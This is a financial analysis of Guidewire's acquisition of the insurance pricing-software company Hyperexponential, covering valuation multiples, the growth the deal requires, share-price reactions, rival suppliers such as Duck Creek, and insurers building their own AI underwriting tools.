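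Analysts lowered their price targets in response. These are estimates of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. Goldman Sachs cut its target from $255 to $225 but still recommended buying the shares (Kearing, 2026, *Guidewire Software (NYSE:GWRE) Price Target Cut to $225.00*). The new target was still 65% above the share price, which implies a share price of about $136. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) cut its target from $250 to $215 and still expected the shares to outperform (Griffin, 2026, *Guidewire Software (NYSE:GWRE) Given New $215.00 Price Target*).

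Guidewire made up much of the shortfall in the next quarter. Guidewire (2026) reported on 3 September that ARR had reached $1.242 billion by the end of July, $95 million more than in April. That quarterly increase was nearly half of the year's total increase of $201 million. Guidewire also lost a smaller share of its ARR to departing customers and reduced contracts than in any previous year since it began measuring this.

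The shares nevertheless fell 20.6% the next day. StockStory's *Why Guidewire Software (GWRE) Shares Are Falling Today* (2026) attributed the fall to the revenue forecast for the quarter to October, whose midpoint of $375 million was below the $387.6 million analysts expected. Google later listed the shares at about $144. A 20.6% fall to that price would have removed roughly $3 billion from Guidewire's market value, which is more than the maximum it could pay for Hyperexponential.

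Briefing.com's *Guidewire Software plunges as back-end loaded ARR growth clouds a strong FY27* (2026) added a second reason, which is that Guidewire's larger cloud contracts increasingly start small and grow in later years. If an insurer agrees to pay $2 million in the first year and $5 million by the fourth, ARR at first counts only the $2 million. Guidewire also publishes "fully ramped" ARR, which includes the fixed price increases in the first five years of each signed contract. In July that figure was $1.578 billion, $336 million more than ordinary ARR.

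Guidewire already had contracts for future growth worth about four times what Hyperexponential would add. Investors worried about how long that growth would take to arrive.

### Slowing growth as a motive

The purchase may have been a response to the share price, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it. Guidewire's managers may also have a personal interest in the deal, because the company uses ARR and other measures to set executives' incentive pay. Hyperexponential would help them meet their targets if the board counts purchased ARR. Boards often adjust for purchases, though, and it isn't clear whether Guidewire's will.

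But Guidewire was turning to new products before growth became a concern. On the December 2025 call, when ARR was growing 21%, management told investors that it would put more and more of its energy into new products. Guidewire signed eight deals for its pricing software, PricingCenter, and 14 for ProNavigator in the quarter to July 2026, Briefing.com reported. One of the PricingCenter deals was with Nationwide, a large American insurer.

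Guidewire's forecast also implies slower growth in percentage terms but not in dollars. The company expects to end fiscal 2027 at $1.450 billion to $1.460 billion, and the midpoint is $218 million above the figure at the start of the year. That increase is larger than the one in fiscal 2026, but it is a smaller percentage because the company has grown.

Companies usually need months to negotiate a purchase of this size, so the talks may have begun before the September fall. Hyperexponential could also do little about revenue in the quarter to October, the main disappointment that day. The slowdown probably made the purchase more attractive and may have affected its timing, but the gap in Guidewire's products for large commercial risks would have existed without it.

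### What 650 basis points imply about the price

Guidewire's forecast implies roughly $81 million of added ARR, which is also the best available estimate of Hyperexponential's own ARR. That figure is calculated from July's total of $1,242 million. Guidewire starts fiscal 2027 from $1,237 million because it updates its exchange rates at the end of each year, and on that base the figure is $80 million. On either base, $1.7 billion is about 21 times the added ARR, and the full $2.1 billion, including the earnout, is about 26 times.

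The forecast is for "at least" 650 basis points, so the actual multiple could be lower. It could also be higher. Growth in fiscal 2027 compares 31 July 2027 with 31 July 2026, so the $80 million is probably what Guidewire expects Hyperexponential to have in July 2027, nine months after the two sides agreed on the price. If Hyperexponential is growing 40% a year, it would have had only about $62 million in October 2026.

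| Assumption | Hyperexponential's ARR | $1.7 billion as a multiple | $2.1 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 650 basis points | $80 million | 21 | 26 |
| 750 basis points | $93 million | 18 | 23 |
| 650 basis points, including nine months of growth at 40% a year | $62 million | 27 | 34 |

Alternatively, Guidewire might count only the contracts in force when the deal closes as inorganic, and treat later sales as organic. In that case, the $80 million would be closer to Hyperexponential's current size.

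The two companies may also calculate ARR differently. Guidewire includes term licenses, subscriptions, support and hosting, and excludes perpetual licenses and professional services. A young software company might include a contract from the day a customer signs it, even if the subscription starts six months later. Applying Guidewire's rules to Hyperexponential's contracts could change the total. The exchange rate could also change it, since Hyperexponential is based in London and probably has many contracts in pounds.

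### Comparing the multiple

Guidewire's own shares were much cheaper by this measure. Its market value on 3 December was $12.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Software (GWRE) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, or ten times its ARR of $1.26 billion.

A buyer of Guidewire would also get its cash and take on its debts. At the end of July, Guidewire had $1,215 million in cash and investments and owed $690 million on its convertible notes. Subtracting the $525 million difference from its market value leaves about $12.1 billion, or 9.6 times ARR. This multiple is the better one to compare with Hyperexponential's, because the base price for Hyperexponential is adjusted separately for cash and debt. Guidewire is paying a little over twice as much for each dollar of Hyperexponential's ARR as investors pay for each dollar of Guidewire's.

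Buyers have recently agreed to pay a wide range of multiples for insurance-software companies, though the public figures mostly allow a comparison with revenue rather than ARR. In January 2023 Vista Equity Partners, an American private-equity firm, agreed to buy Duck Creek, which makes core systems as Guidewire does, for about $2.6 billion, or less than nine times its latest annual revenue. In August 2025 Advent, also an American private-equity firm, agreed to pay about $2.5 billion for Sapiens, an Israeli supplier, or less than five times revenue. Guidewire's own market value is 8.5 times its revenue for fiscal 2026.

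CCC's purchase of EvolutionIQ is more like this one because it also joined an established supplier to a smaller, faster-growing AI company. CCC sells software to car insurers and repair shops, and EvolutionIQ makes AI tools for managing disability and injury claims. In December 2024, CCC agreed to pay $730 million, about 15 times the revenue it expected EvolutionIQ to bring in the following year. Guidewire's multiple is about 40% higher, but the comparison is inexact because Guidewire's is a multiple of ARR and CCC's is a multiple of revenue.

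These prices suggest that Guidewire's main aim was not a better growth figure for fiscal 2027. At five times revenue, $1.7 billion would buy a company like Sapiens that has $340 million in annual revenue. Only some of that revenue would be recurring, but it could still add far more ARR than Hyperexponential's $80 million. Guidewire instead agreed to pay a high price relative to revenue for a small company, which makes sense if it wanted the product or expected the company to grow for years.

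### What the further 150 basis points require

Purchased ARR raises the growth rate for only one year, so if nothing else changed, the rate would fall back in fiscal 2028. Guidewire's second forecast is for at least 150 basis points of extra organic growth a year, which would offset part of that fall.

Suppose Guidewire's existing business grows at a rate g, Hyperexponential grows at a rate h, and Hyperexponential makes up a share w of their combined ARR at the start of the year. The combined growth rate is

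(1 − w) × g + w × h = g + w × (h − g).

Hyperexponential's extra contribution is the second part, w × (h − g). A small company has to grow much faster than a large one to noticeably change the total.

At the midpoint of Guidewire's current forecast, its existing business would have ARR of $1,455 million in July 2027. Adding Hyperexponential's $80 million brings the total to $1,535 million, so Hyperexponential's share, w, is 5.2%. Dividing 1.5 percentage points by 0.052 gives a gap of about 29 points between the two growth rates. If Guidewire's existing business keeps growing at just under 18%, Hyperexponential would have to grow about 46% in fiscal 2028.

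The growth rate Hyperexponential needs falls as it becomes a larger part of the company. The table assumes that Hyperexponential adds exactly 150 basis points each year and that Guidewire's existing business doesn't slow further.

| Fiscal year | Share of combined ARR at the start | Gap needed | Growth needed | Hyperexponential's ARR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5.2% | 29 points | 46% | $118 million |
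| 2029 | 6.4% | 23 points | 41% | $166 million |
| 2030 | 7.6% | 20 points | 37% | $228 million |

The forecast implies that Hyperexponential will nearly triple its ARR in three years. Young software companies sometimes manage this, but there is little public evidence that Hyperexponential will. The premium priced with its software grew by about two-thirds in a year, but its fees may have grown more slowly, because a large insurer that moves several more lines of business onto the software may get a discount.

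If Guidewire's own growth slowed to 14%, Hyperexponential would need to grow only 43% to produce a 29-point gap. Guidewire could then meet the 150-point forecast while its total growth fell, so an investor would need to look at total growth as well as the 150-point figure.

Share buybacks provide another test of the acquisition price. In fiscal 2026 Guidewire spent $606.3 million on its own shares, at an average of $148.41. That is close to the share price in early December 2026, when the company's market value was ten times its ARR. Spending $1.7 billion on buybacks at that price would in effect give the remaining shareholders another $170 million of ARR, about twice what Hyperexponential brings. If that ARR grew at just under 18% a year, it would reach $325 million after four years and $383 million after five.

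On the table's assumptions, Hyperexponential would reach about $307 million after four years and $407 million after five, overtaking the buyback during the fifth. This comparison treats a dollar of ARR as equally valuable in both businesses. Guidewire's existing contracts already produce a profit, while Hyperexponential seems to lose money, so the purchase would take longer to catch up on profit. But the calculation leaves out any help Hyperexponential gives Guidewire in keeping current customers.

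### Cross-selling and charging by premium

Hyperexponential may not have to grow 46% on its own, because cross-selling would also count as organic growth. Guidewire could offer Hyperexponential's software to the more than 570 insurers that use Guidewire's products, or offer PolicyCenter to Hyperexponential's customers in London.

If Hyperexponential could have grown 30% a year as an independent company, that growth would add about 65 basis points to the combined growth rate in fiscal 2028. Cross-selling would have to add the other 85, or about $13 million on combined ARR of $1,535 million. If the average contract were worth $1 million a year, Guidewire would need to sign about 13 contracts that neither company would have won alone. That seems possible with 570 customers, though many of them mostly insure cars and homes and have less use for software for pricing individual risks such as a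 factory.

Guidewire charges insurers more as they run more business through its software, which could make such sales easier. Webull's *Guidewire (GWRE) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* describes extra revenue from customers whose direct written premium, the premium on policies they sell themselves, had grown beyond a baseline in their contracts.

Suppose an insurer has $2 billion of premium in PolicyCenter and Guidewire offers it Hyperexponential's software for one extra basis point of that premium. This would cost the insurer $200,000 a year (0.0001 × $2 billion). Guidewire already knows the premium and has a contract that refers to it, so the two sides only have to agree on the rate. If the insurer's premium grows to $2.2 billion, the fee rises to $220,000 without a new sale.

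One basis point would be a low price compared with the average of about 11 basis points that Hyperexponential's customers seem to pay on the premium they price with its software. At that average, $13 million of cross-selling would require about $12 billion of additional premium, compared with $130 billion at one basis point. The average is only a rough guide, because Hyperexponential may not charge by premium.

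The fee should also apply to less than the insurer's full premium. If only $500 million of the $2 billion comes from risks that underwriters price one by one, the insurer could reasonably refuse to pay for the rest. A fee of one basis point would then bring in $50,000.

A supplier that charges by premium earns less when insurance prices fall. If competition reduces an insurer's premium by 5%, a fee of $200,000 becomes $190,000, even though the underwriters use the software as much as before. Commercial insurance prices were softening in 2026, so this could affect Hyperexponential's products sooner than the products Guidewire sells to car insurers. Contracts often set a minimum payment, which would limit the loss.

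Charging a percentage of premium also gives the supplier a slight conflict of interest, because it loses revenue when its software leads an insurer to drop unprofitable customers. Suppose an insurer learns from better pricing that it loses 20 cents on every dollar of premium from a group of factories, and stops insuring them. If the factories paid $100 million a year in premium, the insurer saves $20 million a year, while a supplier charging 11 basis points loses $110,000. That loss is small compared with the value of a satisfied customer, but a fee per user or per pricing model would avoid the problem.

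### The share price after the announcement

There is little public information on how investors responded on 27 October. Two hours before the New York market opened that day, 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the forecast of 6.5 points "resets the growth math investors have been modeling". The article did not give a share-price move for the day.

Guidewire's shares did not suffer a large and lasting fall after the announcement. Google listed them at about $144 in September, and they closed 6% higher, at $153.00, on 2 December. But many things besides the deal could have moved the price in between, including a recovery from September's fall.

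Even an exact figure for 27 October would be hard to interpret. StockStory reported that Guidewire's shares had moved by more than 5% on 39 days in the year to early September, or about one trading day in six. If investors had decided that Guidewire, worth $12.6 billion, was overpaying by $500 million, that would justify a fall of about 4%, which would hardly stand out from the shares' usual movements.

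Guidewire's shares fell after it reported quarterly results on 3 December, even though revenue and earnings beat analysts' forecasts. Revenue in the quarter to October was $381 million, against an expected $376 million, and adjusted earnings were 90 cents a share, against an expected 72. Jeff Cooper, Guidewire's chief financial officer, said that ARR, revenue and operating income were all above the company's forecast range.

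24/7 Wall St. didn't give the size of that fall. Its share-price page shows a drop of 1.8% to $150.26 on the same day, but that drop came before the results, which were released just after regular trading ended at 4 p.m. in New York.

The forecasts probably explain much of the fall. Guidewire now expected fiscal 2027 revenue of $1.70 billion to $1.72 billion without Hyperexponential, compared with the $1.707 billion to $1.727 billion it had forecast in September. It had not raised the range even though first-quarter revenue was $6 million above the midpoint of its forecast for that quarter, so it expected no more from the remaining three quarters than before, and perhaps a little less. The headline of IT-Times' *Versicherungs-Software im Fokus* (2026) also pointed to lowered expectations for the second quarter.

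ARR had risen by about $23 million since July, roughly a tenth of the increase Guidewire forecast for the year. A slow start isn't unusual for a company that added nearly half of its new ARR in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, but it left most of the forecast growth for later in the year, which had already drawn complaints in September.

The deal may also have contributed, because of its integration costs and the expected reduction in operating income. However, investors had known the price for more than five weeks, so the deal could explain a new fall only if the results revealed something new about it or made investors more worried about paying for it. Guidewire's shares had also fallen after good quarterly results in June and September, before the deal, so the forecasts were probably the main cause in December.

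### Analysts' views

Most of the analysts' opinions on record predate the deal. On 4 September, the day of the large fall, Citigroup raised its target from $137 to $181 and kept a neutral rating, according to *Guidewire Software (NYSE:GWRE) Price Target Raised to $181.00* (Sanders, 2026). The old target was below the share price even after the fall, so Citigroup was probably correcting an outdated estimate. Peter Heckmann of D.A. Davidson had a target of $222 on 8 September, and Rishi Jaluria of RBC kept his at $215 a week later.

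Of the 13 analysts on Google's list from that time, 11 recommended buying the shares and two recommended holding them. Their average price target was $216.45. In early December, 24/7 Wall St. published an average of $211.07, 2.5% lower. The two averages may include different analysts, and some targets may have been set before 27 October. Still, the average would probably have moved further if many analysts had thought the purchase a serious mistake or a great success.

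The average price target in December was also 40% above the share price. This is weak evidence that the shares were cheap, because analysts' targets tend to be optimistic. Goldman Sachs was recommending the shares at $255 shortly before they fell to about $136.

There is even less information on what analysts asked Guidewire's managers about Hyperexponential. 24/7 Wall St.'s report on the December results quotes no questions or answers about the deal. The most useful answers for the forecasts would give Hyperexponential's ARR on the day the deal closes and its growth over the previous year. An analyst could then calculate the actual multiple, now estimated at 21, and judge whether growth of 46% would continue Hyperexponential's recent record or sharply improve on it.

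## Responses from rival suppliers and the position of shared customers

Growth of 46% would far outpace Hyperexponential's market. Duck Creek, which competes with Guidewire in core systems, cites estimates from the research firm Everest Group that the world market for underwriting technology was worth $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and was growing 12.5% a year. Hyperexponential's estimated $80 million of ARR is about 1% of that market. Some of its new sales could come from insurers that still price in spreadsheets, but it would have to win the rest against other suppliers.

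### Which rivals compete with which company

Duck Creek's chief executive, Hardeep Gulati, says the company has more than 370 customers, including 33 of the 50 largest insurers in North America (*Duck Creek hosts Formation conference amid strong demand*, Vietnam Investment Review). Guidewire has more than 570 customers. Large insurers often run different core systems in different countries or lines of business, so the two companies probably share some customers. Sapiens, Majesco and Insurity also sell core systems and compete mainly with Guidewire.

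Earnix, Akur8 and Radar, which is from the broker and consulting firm WTW, help actuaries build pricing models. They are best known in car and home insurance, so they compete most directly with PricingCenter. They also compete with Hyperexponential when an insurer wants one tool for all its actuaries. In a comparison on a personal website, Alok reports that practitioners give up some detailed control in return for Akur8's automation. Losing that control would matter more when insuring factories than cars, because actuaries have fewer claims to work from and have to make more of the choices themselves.

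Other companies sell software for underwriting tasks other than pricing. An underwriting workbench puts a submission's documents, tasks and approvals on one screen. Federato and Send make workbenches, and Cytora's software reads submissions and routes them. All three compete with Hyperexponential's Triage and AI agents more than with its pricing models. Applied Systems, which sells software to insurance brokers, bought Cytora in 2025. Applied could eventually connect a broker's system directly to an insurer's, which would reduce the need for software that reads emails.

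| Supplier | Owner or investors | Main product | Main competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck Creek | Vista Equity Partners, since 2023 | Core systems, plus Send's workbench | Guidewire and Hyperexponential |
| Sapiens | Advent, which agreed to buy it in 2025 | Core systems | Guidewire |
| Majesco | Thoma Bravo, since 2020 | Core systems | Guidewire |
| Insurity | GI Partners, since 2019, and TA Associates | Core systems | Guidewire |
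| Earnix | Investors including Insight Partners | Pricing software | PricingCenter, and Hyperexponential in part |
| Akur8 | Investors including One Peak | Pricing software | PricingCenter, and Hyperexponential in part |
| Radar | WTW | Pricing software | PricingCenter, and Hyperexponential in part |
| Federato | Investors including Goldman Sachs | Workbench and AI agents | Hyperexponential |
| Cytora | Applied Systems, since 2025 | Submission reading and routing | Hyperexponential |

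Once the deal closes, every company in the table will compete with some part of Guidewire, and Duck Creek will come closest to matching the whole. On 7 July, 16 weeks before Guidewire agreed to buy Hyperexponential, Duck Creek (2026) announced that it had bought Send. It called the result the only platform of its kind to join underwriting by AI agents to a core system. Gulati gave much the same reasons for that purchase as Guidewire's managers later gave for theirs. In a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *Business Moves* (2026), he called underwriting one of insurers' most critical priorities and promised them a single platform.

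Send is smaller than Hyperexponential. It employs more than 150 people and has raised about $10.7 million in equity, according to Coverager's *Duck Creek acquires underwriting platform Send*. That is roughly an eighth of what Hyperexponential raised. Insurers use Send's software for more than $26 billion of premium a year, compared with Hyperexponential's $75 billion, though some policies may be in both totals.

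The two products also do different work. Send's software takes a submission through intake, risk assessment, approvals and the final quote, and shows the underwriter the pricing inputs. Duck Creek's announcement doesn't describe a tool for actuaries to build and release models for unusual risks. Duck Creek could add one by working with a pricing company or buying one. In the meantime, an insurer could organize its work in Send and calculate its prices in Hyperexponential. The two companies connected their products in 2024, when neither belonged to a supplier of core systems.

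### Rivals' moves since October

None of these rivals appears to have commented publicly on the deal by 5 December 2026. It is hard to judge from their silence how seriously they take it, because most are private companies and don't hold public earnings calls where an analyst could ask about it. Suppliers that share customers with Hyperexponential also have a reason to stay quiet, since criticism could worry those customers.

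Duck Creek made the clearest moves after 27 October. In November, Duck Creek (2026) appointed Grant Hodgkinson as vice president of product for underwriting, to develop Send for complex commercial and specialty insurance. In early December, Duck Creek (2026) announced that XS Global, an international specialty insurance group, had chosen its software to unify core operations and data.

Neither move looks like a response to Guidewire. Companies often spend months filling a senior post, and an insurance group usually takes longer than five weeks to choose a core system. Both moves continue a plan that Duck Creek had followed all year. In April, Duck Creek (2026) launched a platform for AI agents, along with new underwriting and claims applications. On 10 June, Duck Creek (2026) committed to supporting the London market, including insurers at Lloyd's. It bought Send four weeks later. In early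 October, before Guidewire's deal, Duck Creek (2026) added managers for underwriting and for growth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

If Guidewire or Duck Creek was responding to the other, the dates make it more likely to have been Guidewire. By July, Duck Creek had a core system, a platform for AI agents and an underwriting product for the London market. Guidewire had no equivalent underwriting product. But Guidewire may have started talking to Hyperexponential before July, and it and Duck Creek could have independently reached the same conclusion about what insurers wanted.

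### When a rival supplies the core system

An insurer might keep its policies in Duck Creek, organize submissions in Send and price risks in Hyperexponential. Before July, three separate companies supplied these products. Once Guidewire's deal closes, Duck Creek will own the first two and Guidewire, its main rival, will own Hyperexponential, but the insurer's data must still pass between the three products every day.

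The companies have to share information to keep a connection working. If Duck Creek plans to change how its system receives new policies in March, it might give partners a test version in January so that Hyperexponential's programmers can adapt their side before the change. After the purchase, those programmers will work for Guidewire, and they could learn from the test version what Duck Creek is about to release. Duck Creek might therefore wait until March to share it, and the connection could then fail for several weeks.

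Losing the basic connection would be a manageable nuisance. If the insurer sells 50 policies a week and staff need 20 minutes to retype each one, it would add about 17 hours of work a week. A failure would do more damage if AI agents relied on the connection for claims histories, because the insurer would then have to go back to the broker's list of claims and might quote too low a price without noticing.

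Information about customers can be just as sensitive. An insurer planning to replace its core system might tell Hyperexponential a year in advance, so that the pricing software is ready. Guidewire's sales staff would like to know about the plan, as would Duck Creek's if the insurer told Send. Suppliers can forbid staff who work on underwriting software to pass on such plans, but the insurer cannot easily check that they comply. It may therefore tell both suppliers less and get worse support.

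Insurers already accept some arrangements of this kind. WTW's brokers negotiate with insurers on behalf of customers, while another part of WTW sells those insurers Radar, which they use to set prices. An insurer that uses Radar has to trust WTW to keep its pricing models away from the brokers. Contracts and internal barriers seem to satisfy some insurers, though others may have avoided Radar because of this risk.

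In the passage that Duck Creek cites, Everest Group says insurers are moving from customizing their core systems to using a separate software layer that coordinates underwriting. Such a layer appeals to insurers partly because it can work with any core system, including several at once. An insurance group with Guidewire in Canada and Duck Creek in the United States could give all its underwriters the same screen. If the owner of one core system also owns the layer, the group has to ask whether the layer will work equally well with the other system.

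### Promises and incentives to stay open

When Duck Creek bought Send, it promised to keep selling Send as a separate product that integrates with all core systems, and it kept Send's chief executive, Andy Moss, in charge of it. It also promised "deeper integration" for customers who use Duck Creek's core system. An insurer that uses PolicyCenter can therefore expect Send to work, but not as well as it does with Duck Creek's system.

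Guidewire doesn't appear to have made a comparable public promise about Hyperexponential. The open platform it launched on the day of the deal could let other companies' agents work with Guidewire's core system, but insurers on Duck Creek need to know whether Hyperexponential's software will keep working with Duck Creek's. Insurers that use Hyperexponential with a core system other than Guidewire's don't seem to have commented publicly.

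Guidewire's record with partners is mildly reassuring. Guidewire said its marketplace already had more than 250 partner integrations when Hyperexponential joined the partner program in 2024. It also said that Earnix, which competes with PricingCenter, was among 16 companies that added extensions in a more recent quarter. But those extensions make Guidewire's core system more useful, so Guidewire benefits even when a customer chooses a rival's pricing software. Guidewire wouldn't get that benefit from a good connection between Hyperexponential and Duck Creek, which would make Duck Creek's core system more useful.

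The price gives Guidewire a stronger reason to keep the product open to other core systems. If half of Hyperexponential's $80 million of ARR comes from insurers that use those systems, Guidewire is paying around $850 million for their contracts, at about 21 times ARR. Neglecting those insurers' connections would put that revenue at risk, along with the growth Guidewire has forecast. The former shareholders would also object, since the earnout depends on recurring revenue.

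Guidewire might accept such losses if many insurers moved to PolicyCenter as a result, but insurers seldom change core systems. Webull reports that Guidewire kept more than 99% of the ARR from its main suite of core products in the year to January 2026. If it lost 1% every year, it would still have about 90% after ten years. If Duck Creek's customers are nearly as loyal, few of them would replace their core system to get a better connection to their pricing software, and more would replace the pricing software instead.

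Large customers can also put pressure on suppliers. The legal notice in the Qusar release lists as a business risk Guidewire's reliance on a relatively small number of large customers for much of its revenue and ARR. If one of them runs two core systems and wants Hyperexponential to work with both, Guidewire has a good reason to agree. A small insurer whose only core system is from Majesco has much less influence.

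Insurers could protect themselves by requiring, in their contracts with Hyperexponential, a year's notice before it drops a connection, the right to export their models and pricing records, and limits on who at Guidewire may see their plans. Such terms are easiest to get before a renewal, while the supplier still needs the insurer's signature. They don't oblige Duck Creek to share anything, so insurers would need similar terms in their Duck Creek contracts too.

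A large group could also build its own data hub and have each supplier connect to it. If the group had four core systems and three underwriting tools, connecting each core system directly to each tool would take 12 links. A hub would take seven, and no supplier would need to see another's plans. For an insurer with one core system and one pricing tool, a hub would replace one link with two, so it would rarely be worth building.

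### The price of a single supplier

An insurer that already uses PolicyCenter has more to gain from the deal. It can go to one company when a connection fails, and it may get a discount for buying both products, though that discount can also make it harder to leave.

In the earlier example, an insurer would pay $4 million a year for PolicyCenter and $2 million for Hyperexponential's software, or $5 million for both. Suppose another company offers equally good pricing software for $1.5 million. An insurer that switched to it and kept PolicyCenter would lose the discount and pay $5.5 million in total, so the competitor would have to charge less than $1 million to win the customer on price.

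The insurer still saves $1 million a year compared with buying the products separately, so the bundle is a good deal as long as the terms last. But if competitors stop competing for Guidewire's customers because they can't match the discount, Guidewire could reduce it at the next renewal. Insurers could limit that risk by asking for a separate price for each product and fixing the discount for several years.

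Duck Creek can offer a similar bundle with Send. Bundles most threaten companies without a core system, such as Federato and Earnix. These companies could present themselves as neutral, and an insurer with several core systems might pay extra for that. They could also sell themselves to a core-system supplier that lacks their product, which would leave insurers with fewer neutral choices.

### Insurers that build their own tools

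An insurer could avoid the problem by building its own underwriting software on a general AI model. In December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described many business applications as essentially databases with rules attached, and predicted that AI agents would take over the rules. If he is right, an insurer could keep its core system as the database and have its own agents handle submissions. Microsoft sells AI services to companies that would build such agents, so it would benefit from that change.

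The American insurer AIG has been the most public about building its own underwriting tools. It told investors in March 2025 that it was working on them with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Palantir, which makes data software. In a statement that Anthropic published that July, AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, said that early use had cut the time to review business to less than a fifth and that data accuracy had risen from 75% to over 90%.

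If accuracy means the share of fields that are correct, a submission with 40 fields would go from ten errors to four or fewer. That is a large improvement, but someone still has to find the remaining errors. The figures come from AIG and its supplier. They concern reading and reviewing submissions, so they don't show that a general model can set a price.

AIG's project also shows that insurers who build their own tools rarely do without suppliers. AIG controls how its tools work, but it depends on Anthropic and Palantir. It could probably replace the AI model more easily than an insurer could replace a core system, particularly if its engineers kept the rules and data separate from the model.

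In January 2026, Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic to develop its own AI agents, including some that process claims documents. By June, Allianz Commercial also had 13 pricing tools from Hyperexponential. Allianz evidently thought it still needed specialist pricing software even with access to a general model, at least in that part of its business.

Whether an insurer would save money by building its own pricing software depends heavily on its size. At about 11 basis points of premium, an insurer that prices $500 million with Hyperexponential's software would pay $550,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers at $300,000 each. An insurer with $10 billion would pay $11 million, enough for 36 engineers. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for building, because large customers usually negotiate lower rates and in-house teams also need actuaries, testers and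 computing power. Even so, the largest insurers have the strongest financial reason to build, and Guidewire needs customers like them to justify the acquisition price.

Suppliers answer that pricing is the hard part. Ryu made that argument about other AI products, but it applies equally to those an insurer builds itself. A team could use a general model to write a pricing tool in Python, and the tool would give the same answer every time, as Hyperexponential's engines do. But the team would still have to build version control, approval limits and an audit trail, and the insurer would have to maintain them after the original programmers had left. General AI models make all of this easier to write, which weakens the suppliers' argument, but it would still need testing.

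Suppliers also sell tools for insurers that want to build part of the software themselves. Duck Creek's April platform lets insurers deploy and govern agents, and the company advertises decisions that can be audited and extended. Guidewire's Agentic Framework lets insurers choose the AI model. With either product, insurers can design their own agents but run them on the supplier's platform, so the supplier still earns a fee and sits between the agent and the core system.

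An insurer could instead build the agent that reads submissions and buy only the pricing engine. The insurer's own software would pass the inputs to Hyperexponential and the finished terms to Duck Creek, so the two rivals would have less need to share plans. Guidewire would still sell the pricing engine, but not Triage or the newer agents, which are among the products it is counting on to make underwriting "agentic".
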